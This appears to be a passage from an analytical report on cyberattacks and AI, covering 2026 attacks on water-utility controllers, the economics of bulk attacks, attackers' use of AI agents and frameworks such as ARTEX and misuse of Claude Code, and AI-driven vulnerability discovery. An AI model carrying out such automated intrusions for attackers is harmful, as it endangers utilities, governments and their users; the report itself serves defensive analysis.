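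More than 70% of the exposed devices in the United States were on mobile networks. Half of the exposed devices worldwide were a single model, from one of the two families that attackers targeted in July. Rockwell discontinued the other family in 2022, and Forescout expects no more patches for it.

Forescout also looked for exposed controllers in the cities that had reported attacks, and found 22. Their firmware versions indicated that 19 had a flaw from 2017 that an update would have removed. This is strong evidence of how long industrial patches can go uninstalled, but weak evidence about the attacks. An attacker could use the flaw only if the owner had switched on a particular protocol, which Forescout could not confirm. CyberScoop points out that Forescout did not say the 22 controllers had been attacked or belonged to the affected utilities. Forescout also searched a week after the attacks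 began, when some victims had probably already taken their controllers offline.

Forescout found no confirmation that the July attackers exploited any CVE, and said the publicly described effects did not require one. The KEV list contained only one flaw in Rockwell controllers, and that flaw did not affect the two controller families the attackers targeted. A utility could therefore have patched every flaw on the list and still lost control of its pumps.

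### Whether the attackers used AI

No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI. The notices from the FBI, EPA and CISA do not mention it, and the attackers had little need for it, because changing a password on an open controller doesn't take much skill.

A 2024 OpenAI report on malicious use of its models described questions that CyberAv3ngers had allegedly asked. According to Censys, one was about default passwords for Niagara building systems. Censys knows of no Iranian attacks on those systems, and anyone could probably have found the same information in a manual.

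The AI-generated scripts that US officials warned about in August 2026 are more significant. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, says attackers used AI to write the scripts from public information about Siemens controllers and disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They name no group and do not connect the scripts to the July attacks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

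The lack of evidence of AI use in July does not rule it out. A changed password looks the same in a controller's records whether a person or an AI system wrote the script that changed it. Investigators can usually recognise AI-written code only if they obtain the code itself.

Even so, the 2023 campaign exploited much the same weakness when AI models were far weaker, and it compromised at least 75 devices. The July 2026 count of more than 100 is similar, although it counts systems rather than devices and includes attempts. On present evidence, most of the harm in July is part of the baseline, $R_0$, and little of it is due to uplift from AI.

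### What limited the harm

The attackers needed only open access to cause disruption. According to the FBI and EPA, the effect depended on the controller's model, its purpose, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. A utility that loses a controller used only for monitoring can send someone to check the tank, but losing one that runs a pump may cause low pressure or a flood within hours unless someone operates the pump by hand.

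Manual operation was therefore an important protection, and it had also worked in Aliquippa in 2023. It requires enough trained staff. A small utility can send people to one or two pump stations, but staffing 14 lift stations at once would be much harder.

The variety among water systems also limited the threat. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that successful attacks on individual small utilities do not pose a broad threat to the public, because water systems are widely distributed and use very different equipment. Most American cities run their own water systems, and no single controller can shut down the supply of a whole state.

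But many utilities have similar equipment, because contractors often install the same controllers, modems and settings for many customers. The FBI and EPA noticed such similarities among several July victims and warned that they could help attackers repeat a successful attack elsewhere. Umbelino gives the example of a contractor with twenty identical sites, where an attacker who gets into one can use the same password and settings at the other nineteen.

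Variety in equipment hinders sabotage more than it hinders simple disruption. An attacker who wants to override safety limits has to understand both the controller and the plant, and CyberAv3ngers reportedly spent 18 months preparing to do so across several manufacturers' products. Locking operators out requires almost no knowledge of the plant. If AI makes unfamiliar controllers quicker to learn, this variety will protect utilities less than it did in July, but staff who can run the pumps by hand will be just as useful.

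## How AI changes the cost and pace of attacks

Thousands of Rockwell controllers had been on the open internet for years before the attacks of July 2026, and attackers had left most of them alone. Attackers also leave most computers with weak passwords or missing patches alone. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm in a given year, even though so many are vulnerable.

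### When an attack is worth running

They explain that anyone who attacks people in bulk needs the average attack to be profitable. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account, because some people use the name as a password. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Let $p$ be the share of targets that pay, $G$ the gain from each one that does, and $C$ the cost of attacking one target, whether or not the attack succeeds. The attack is worth running across many targets only if

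$$pG > C.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of targets yield $500 each and the rest yield nothing. The average gain is $10 per target before costs. An attack that costs $40 in labour per target loses $30 on average, while one that costs $1 in computing earns $9.

| Share of targets that pay | Expected gain per target | Profit at $40 per target | Profit at $1 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
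| 10% | $50.00 | $10.00 | $49.00 |
| 2% | $10.00 | −$30.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.5% | $2.50 | −$37.50 | $1.50 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | −$39.50 | −$0.50 |

An attack that costs $40 per target breaks even when 8% of targets pay, and one that costs $1 breaks even when 0.2% pay. In a group where the share who would pay falls between those figures, the attacker's labour costs protect everyone, including people with weak passwords. If a computer can do the same work for $1, the group loses that protection even though its members' security measures are no weaker.

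The cost of breaking in is only part of $C$. Herley (2014) argues in a follow-up article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, that turning access into money is usually much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to send the money on in a form banks can't recall, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. If that work cost $450 for each paying victim in the example, the real gain would be $50, and the $1 attack would only break even. AI that makes break-ins cheaper does not automatically make turning access into money cheaper. But criminals have found better ways to get paid since 2014. Herley mentioned ransomware as one of several possibilities, limited by victims who kept good backups, and it has since become a large criminal business.

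Attackers also have to choose their targets, which Herley shows is hard when profitable targets are rare. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find signs that are 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the others. This factor is roughly $T/d$, where $T$ is the success rate the attacker needs and $d$ is the share of targets that are profitable. With a gain of $500, a $40 attack needs one success in 12.5 attempts, so the factor is 800. A $1 attack needs one success in 500, so the factor falls to 20. Few public facts about a company make it 800 times more likely to be worth attacking, but its industry or size might make it 20 times more likely.

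Herley proposes a defence based on the same arithmetic, which is to create decoys that look profitable and waste the attacker's effort. In the example, decoys that outnumbered real targets nine to one would reduce the paying share from 2% to 0.2%, the point at which the $1 attack stops making money. Competition between criminals could also reduce profits. Attacks that reach huge numbers of people are conspicuous, so they attract rivals as well as defenders, and each attacker's average gain may shrink as others go after the same victims.

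### Small products and individual victims

Because labour was expensive, criminals usually preferred attacks that would work on the most people, such as exploiting a flaw in software with millions of users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models weaken this preference. An attacker could use a model to find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each, instead of searching for one well-hidden flaw in a product with millions. An attacker could also tailor an attack to each victim, which was previously too laborious to do in bulk. For example, a model could read a million social media accounts to find personal details such as the names of people's dogs.

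Suppose a thousand products have 5,000 users each, as many in total as one product with five million. If an expert's search costs $3,000 per product, searching them all costs $3 million. If each search instead takes $30 of computing, the total is $30,000, about what Ablon and Bogart estimated for the labour behind a single zero-day exploit. These search costs are hypothetical, but they show why it matters less how many users a product has as searching gets cheaper.

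This is also a problem for the baseline, because the best data on flaws come from large projects such as Linux and Chromium, which many people examine. Obscure products may contain far more easily found flaws that nobody has catalogued, since few people have had a reason to look.

Carlini and colleagues showed that several such attacks were practical with early 2025 models, although some still cost too much to run widely. They expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

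### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley limits this argument to attackers who want money, so it does not apply directly to someone who wants to shut down a water plant. Herley points out that attackers with other goals have often succeeded as soon as they get in. They don't need to turn access into money or maintain an average gain.

Attackers are limited by time and skill. A group that has $H$ hours and needs $h$ hours per target can attack $H/h$ targets. Five people working 40-hour weeks have 200 hours a week, so they can attack ten sites a week if each takes 20 hours, or 200 if AI cuts the human work to one hour per site. Skill is more like an entry requirement. Some proprietary industrial protocols, for example, took Forescout's specialists up to two person-weeks each to understand.

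AI could ease both limits, but it does not give attackers a motive. A government may hold back from sabotage because it fears retaliation or wants to keep its access for a war, and easier attacks change neither reason. AI is therefore likely to help most the people who already wanted to cause disruption but lacked the time or ability. Profit-seeking criminals may also cause disruption unintentionally, since ransomware on a hospital's computers disrupts the hospital.

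### Attacks with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations at once. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, did roughly 80–90% of the work. At that rate the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets if staff time were the only limit. The evidence is unusually direct because the group used Anthropic's own service, where the company could examine its activity.

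In 2026 attackers increasingly used tools that are harder for AI companies to monitor. These tools, which security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, use a language model to plan and carry out stages of a break-in. Many security teams use the same tools to test their own networks. The best known is ARTEX, which attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. By one count, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were on the internet at some point between June and late November, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

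Switzerland has published the most precise figures. Its National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cases on 24 November 2026, and its director, Florian Schütz, gave the numbers two days later. Attackers had used AI agents in five attacks, four of which succeeded. Three of the five were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. There were no major outages, and the agency does not know who was responsible, according to Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*. In its first notice, the agency had said that every attack it knew of succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) says that neither the notice nor Schütz's interview explains the change. A report of a failed attack may have arrived in between.

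The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* says that the agents look for weaknesses, choose their tools, and plan their next steps. Victims reported the cases to the NCSC, some voluntarily, but the agency has not published the evidence that AI was involved. Its examples of what such agents exploit are old weaknesses, such as default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in internet-connected systems. It has not said which weakness let the attackers into each victim's systems.

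Four successes in five attempts is not a reliable success rate, because organisations can report only the attacks they notice, and a successful attack usually leaves more to notice. The Hacker News reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group. In a larger campaign in October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine of them. That is less than 5%, which would be a poor return on weeks of skilled work but may be a good one on a cheap automated campaign. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its figures cover only what it could detect.

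American agencies have given fewer details about a problem that seems much larger. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" by November at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It gives no number and does not separate attempts from break-ins. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, writes that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams, have all been linked to these frameworks. CISA says that, for initial access, the frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations but do not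 change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns using AI to automate cyberattacks around the world. The campaigns had been under way since at least October and affected government, law enforcement and several kinds of critical infrastructure. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, as an executive order from the Trump administration directs agencies to do. Drawing on its own investigations and reports from victims, the FBI says AI has streamlined several phases of an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing data. Attackers often exploit several minor configuration mistakes in combination to gain an administrator's powers. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues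 new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

This use of minor mistakes is a change for defenders, even though the mistakes themselves are old. Organisations usually rank problems by severity and fix the worst first, so the minor ones can wait for years. A human intruder may not have the patience to try every combination of them. The FBI therefore advises fixing whatever lies on a path to critical systems, instead of working down a list of severity scores.

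Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. It also says that none of the weaknesses involved are new and that a typical attacker could already obtain the capabilities the tools offer. The tools add speed, thoroughness and low running costs, which the agency attributes largely to cheap, capable open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. In a forecast for the years to 2027, published on its website, the NCSC had already said that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest patches. It also expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to find new flaws and build exploits, but the attacks reported in late 2026 show much less of that.

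### Time saved and skill replaced

The official accounts agree that AI has made attacks faster and more numerous, but they are less consistent about whether it has made unskilled people dangerous.

Italy's cyber agency believes AI agent frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach that traditional hacking rarely achieves. In the cases it observed, agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about criminals, sees more difficulty for inexperienced attackers. He told Otto that the frameworks are free, but people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for nothing to learn how to run them. Gray is watching for criminals who rent out a ready-made service, as ransomware developers did, because that would remove much of the remaining need for skill.

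The largest documented campaigns also involved groups that were probably skilled already. One is the group that CrowdStrike tracks. Another, described by Microsoft, is a state-aligned Chinese group whose AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The group took over identities belonging to ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and used them to reach the company's customers. According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and supervised the work in the campaigns documented so far. For such groups, AI mainly saves time. There is less evidence that it replaces skill, perhaps partly because investigators put more effort into campaigns by states than into break-ins at small firms.

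Uplift is hard to estimate even from the increase in the speed and number of attacks. The British agency reported a rise in attacks that use AI, which may be larger than the rise in total attacks. Suppose that attackers carried out 1,000 attacks a month by hand last year, and this year carry out 700 by hand and 600 with AI. An agency counting AI-assisted attacks would see an increase of 600, but the total would have risen by only 300. Some of the attacks that CISA and the FBI describe would presumably have happened without AI, since the state groups involved had been spying on governments for years. Nobody has published the totals needed to work out how many.

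The bias also runs in the other direction, because investigators are likely to miss an attacker who uses AI carefully or only to prepare. Current frameworks produce bursts of activity that are easy to spot, but the British agency warns that future ones may not.

These observations partly support both readings of a weak baseline. Hutchins was right that the methods and defences are mostly old, and the British agency says that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agencies' accounts also support Sanabria's view that attackers' limited time had been protecting many weak systems. Richard Horne, the British agency's chief executive, similarly warned that attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

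### What faster attacks do to defenders

Faster attacks give defenders less time to install a patch before a break-in and less time to notice the intruder and limit the damage after one.

Published advice on patching has already become much stricter. The Swiss NCSC tells companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that CISA recommends patching flaws that attackers are known to be using within three days if the flaw has a high impact or the system is publicly exposed. In Qualys's data for 2025, 68% of instances of known exploited flaws were still open after a week. That figure includes internal machines, which are less urgent to patch, but most organisations would have to change how they work to come near either deadline.

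The group in the ConnectWise case sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. An attack that began at six in the evening could give the group this access by nine, long before an office-hours security team returned. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards. This is reasonable for an office network, where a false alarm locks a few people out for an hour. It is riskier for a plant, because automatically isolating a controller could itself stop the pumps.

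Current attack frameworks are noisy enough that a defender who monitors their systems has a good chance of catching them, but most small utilities don't do this monitoring.

### Why few AI-discovered flaws lead to attacks

Data from the first half of 2026 do not show AI causing harm mainly by finding new flaws faster than anyone can fix them, as many people had expected. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That rate of 1.3% is close to the 1.4% for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The flaws came from a record of those reported through Project Glasswing,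 Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its models, and from Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative data.

VulnCheck's wider figures are also reassuring. The number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%, to 495. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, presumably for the same half of each year. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the study, concludes that frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws before the developers do.

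One measure got worse, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, so attackers were not faster on every measure.

The rate for AI-discovered flaws should be low because software companies found many of them in their own products. The companies released a fix with each announcement, so attackers learned of these flaws only once owners could remove them. The rate could stay low even if attackers used AI heavily, as long as defenders did most of the searching.

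Garrity himself warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published. The main AI programmes for finding flaws started only in April and May, so the study covers their first weeks. In VulnCheck's later figures, the share of flaws exploited was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's total had passed 100,000. Because the total is growing, a constant share still means more exploited flaws, and each one adds to the work of the people who install patches.

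The larger difficulty is that the study measures something other than the attacks that governments are now warning about. It ended in June, before ARTEX was released and before the rise that the British agency dates to September. And it counts flaws, not victims. If attackers use $F$ different flaws and break into an average of $m$ machines through each, the number of break-ins through flaws is

$$N = F \times m.$$

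VulnCheck's figures count exploited flaws ($F$), while the agencies describe attackers using AI to reach more organisations through well-known weaknesses, which raises the average number of machines broken into per flaw ($m$). If 500 flaws let attackers into 100 machines each, there are 50,000 break-ins. If AI raises the average to 300 machines, there are 150,000 break-ins, but the list of exploited flaws stays the same.

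VulnCheck's count also leaves out break-ins through default passwords, open controllers and keys that programmers left in public code, because these weaknesses have no CVE numbers.

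## Finding software flaws with AI

Developers automated the search for flaws long before language models, mainly with fuzzers and static analysers. Fuzzers run a program on unusual inputs, and static analysers check source code for known bad patterns without running it.

### What AI adds to older tools

A language model can also check code against what it is supposed to do. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. He says that, unlike older analysers, AI reviewers can detect when code contradicts its comments or breaks the rules of the protocol it implements. They can also check code for platforms on which the developers cannot run their usual tools. But by May 2026 Stenberg had seen AI find only new instances of familiar kinds of mistakes.

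Fuzzers can miss a flaw even when they run the faulty code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

Some of the flaws a model reports when it reviews code are not real. Suppose a hypothetical program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a flaw. A model that catches nine of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would produce about 109 reports, of which about 100 would be false. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that such reports cost almost nothing to generate but take maintainers a long time to check.

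Better systems test a suspected flaw before reporting it. The AI builds a copy of the program, writes a test that should trigger the flaw, and drops the report if the test doesn't trigger it. Mozilla's engineers used this method on Firefox and saw fewer than 15 false positives, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Most came from tests that succeeded only because the AI had changed a setting or used a private function. Even a test without these problems shows only that the program misbehaves, so a person still has to judge whether an attacker could benefit.

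### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US military research agency DARPA ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The systems worked on real projects written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11.

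DARPA's slides and press release both report that systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, but they give different percentages. The slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77% found and 61% patched, dividing by the 70 planted flaws. The press release gives 86% and 68%, which match a division by 63, the number of challenges in the final according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The release describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%.

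The contest's best-known figure, about $152, is the cost per successful task, not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. Demonstrating a flaw, patching it and describing it could each count as a success, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes. They found 54 planted flaws, at about $6,600 each. A single buyer would probably pay less per flaw, since seven teams were searching the same code.

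All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in C, the language most operating systems are written in, but patched none of them. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for applying their systems to important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Big Sleep and Firefox

Google was testing its own AI agent, Big Sleep, on widely used software during the same period. In November 2024 it announced that Big Sleep had found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a small database engine built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Google's researchers tried to find it again by fuzzing but had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time. In July 2025 Google credited Big Sleep with finding another SQLite flaw that attackers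 already knew about and seemed likely to use. A month later it announced the agent's first 20 reported flaws in open-source projects. Big Sleep found and reproduced each one by itself, and a person checked each report before Google sent it.

The Firefox results were much larger. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws that led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and 14 of the flaws were high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement and calls the number extraordinary. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according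 to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

The twelvefold increase from 22 to 271 flaws exaggerates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla was also improving the software around the model and running many searches in parallel, each on a particular file. But the later search had to find flaws that the earlier one had missed, so these changes probably do not explain the whole increase.

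### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, because it judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it gave access to a group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

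Anthropic widened access over the year. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SecurityWeek reports that by August business customers could use Claude Security to scan their code with a later model, Mythos 5, but had no direct access to the model. In October, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access for security professionals. It also launched the OSS Scanner, which *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a free service that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes.

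Accounts of the results often mix the partners' search of their own software with Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects. The May figures come from an Anthropic update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the November figures come from the company's public dashboard, which it updates in batches (Anthropic, 2026).

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | May | High- or critical-severity flaws that partners found in their own software |
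| 23,019 | May | Suspected flaws of any severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects |
| 6,202 | May | Those that the model rated high or critical |
| 1,752 | May | Those of the 6,202 that people had checked |
| 1,587 | May | Those that proved real |
| 1,094 | May | Those that proved real and were also high or critical |
| 37,966 | November | Suspected open-source flaws of any severity |
| 6,376 | November | Those that outside security firms had checked |
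| 6,009 | November | Those that the firms judged real |

The 1,094 confirmed flaws and the partners' 10,000 come from separate searches, so the smaller figure is not what remained of the larger one after checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* combined the two searches and described 10,000 flaws across 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic has not published the stages by which partners confirmed their own findings. It does report that one partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

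The May figures show that the model was better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. People checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that it had rated serious. Of these, 165 were not real, 493 were real but less serious, and the remaining 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove serious. The estimate is reasonable if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, but this can't be confirmed without checking them.

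By November, the share of reviewed flaws judged real had risen to 94.2%. The outside firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 suspected flaws, 83% of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix, so it overstates the share that leads to better security. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure, and knew of 629 patches by November.

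VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, two of which attackers had used. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source search. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and patches it quietly, the flaw appears in neither count.

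Other companies have similar tools. The curl developers have used OpenAI's Codex Security, and OpenAI gave some maintainers early access to another service, Daybreak. Microsoft used its own Security Copilot to examine bootloaders in 2025. In October 2026 alone, it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and it credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

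### How much findings vary between scans

A conventional static analyser gives the same answer each time it scans the same code, but a language model may not. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude models and the analyser made by their employer, Snyk, five times each on ten small JavaScript programs, for a total of 300 scans. Snyk's analyser supplied the reference list of 44 flaws, so the study measures agreement with a commercial product and cannot show which tool is more accurate.

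When a model found a flaw on Snyk's list, it usually found it in every scan. Of 158 such findings, counted separately for each configuration, 134 appeared in all five scans. The models also reported 161 problems that were not on the list, but far less consistently. Only 22 of these appeared in all five scans, and 80 appeared in just one.

The models could report the same flaw in every scan and still be wrong. In one program, they reported the same database flaw in all 25 scans, probably a real one that Snyk's analyser had missed. In another, they also reported a database flaw in all 25 scans, but the code never sent anything to a database.

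This variation makes a single clean scan weak evidence that code is safe. If each scan has a probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ scans finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model finds a particular flaw in one scan out of five, it has a 67% chance of finding it in five scans and an 89% chance in ten. An attacker who runs one more scan than the defender may find a flaw the defender missed.

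Repeating the same scan also has a limit. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a project's past fixes to look for similar mistakes. In ten runs on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, the tool produced between 125 and 147 findings per run and 243 distinct findings overall. Only 56 appeared in every run. Five runs found about 86% of the combined total on average, so later runs added fewer new findings. The study estimated that 302 findings were within the tool's reach.

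People later disclosed and fixed 21 flaws in that version of Pillow. The tool had selected only five of them for the model to examine, so more runs of the same tool could not have found the other 16. Those results therefore don't show that Pillow was running out of flaws.

### Can defenders find every flaw?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said after the April release that the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Stenberg (2026) argues in *Approaching zero bugs?* that AI tools only reveal bugs that already exist, so each fix leaves fewer. Studies from before 2022 found little sign that bugs were running out in large programs that were still growing, but people searched for them far more slowly then.

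A simple model shows what faster searching could achieve. Suppose developers add $a$ flaws a year, and each flaw in the code has the same chance of being found and fixed at any moment, at a rate of $r$ a year. The number of flaws then settles at

$$N = \frac{a}{r}.$$

Alexopoulos and colleagues found a mean lifetime of four years, which corresponds to $r = 0.25$. At that rate, a project that adds 100 flaws a year would contain about 400. If AI reduced the mean lifetime to six months, $r$ would be 2 and the number would settle at 50. It would reach zero only if developers stopped adding flaws. Fixes would jump from 100 a year to an annual rate of 800, then fall back towards 100 as the backlog shrank. Successful searching should therefore produce a surge of reports followed by a decline.

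In the model, the tools can eventually find every flaw. In practice, a new tool may find flaws that older ones could not, and start another surge. This happened with Firefox and with radare2, a software analysis program with over a million lines of code and one hobbyist maintainer, pancake. Pancake had already fixed the bugs found with OpenAI's Daybreak when Anthropic's scanner produced another 372 reports, and spotted no false positives among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*).

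Curl is the best evidence that repeated searching can deplete the flaws left to find in a program. It has only about 176,000 lines of code, and developers have fuzzed and audited it for years. Before Mythos, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. When someone ran Mythos on curl in May 2026, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one of them and rated it low severity.

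A later scan of curl found more vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, of which the maintainers confirmed five. Of the other reports, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, so the confirmed count is a little lower than it would have been in May.

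These scans suggest that serious flaws in curl have become hard to find, but the project still has flaws. By November 2026, its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. They did not expect reports to fall for several months. Whenever they publish a batch of flaws, people use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and for gaps in the new fixes. The code also keeps changing, with more than 300 changes in about three weeks that autumn.

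It therefore seems possible to run out of serious flaws to find in a small, stable and well-funded program. For a browser or an operating system, there is good evidence that AI can remove old flaws much faster than before, but no evidence yet that later models find fewer flaws.

### Cheaper models and the value of early access

Restricting Mythos helped defenders only to the extent that other models could not find the same flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Stenberg went further and called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", saying he had seen no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But curl is a hard test for Mythos, because the easier bugs had already been found with earlier tools and fixed, and Mythos had only one scan, which someone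 other than Stenberg ran.

A more expensive scan is not always better. In the Snyk study, the most expensive configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, cost 5.7 times as much per scan as Opus 4.6 at medium effort but matched the reference list less closely. Security Boulevard reports that a critic of the Firefox announcement spent 75 cents on a scan that found eight flaws, two of which matched flaws Mythos had found. This shows that cheap scans can find some of the same flaws, but it is little evidence that they could find the other 269.

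Small open models, which anyone can download and run, have also reproduced some of the analysis. In April 2026 AISLE, a company that sells a competing service, gave such models the code around several flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and they recovered much of Mythos's reasoning. But AISLE had already chosen the right code, and finding it in a large program is a big part of the work. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three older open models searched whole projects and produced many false alarms. They took one to four hours per project, while a conventional analyser took less than a minute.

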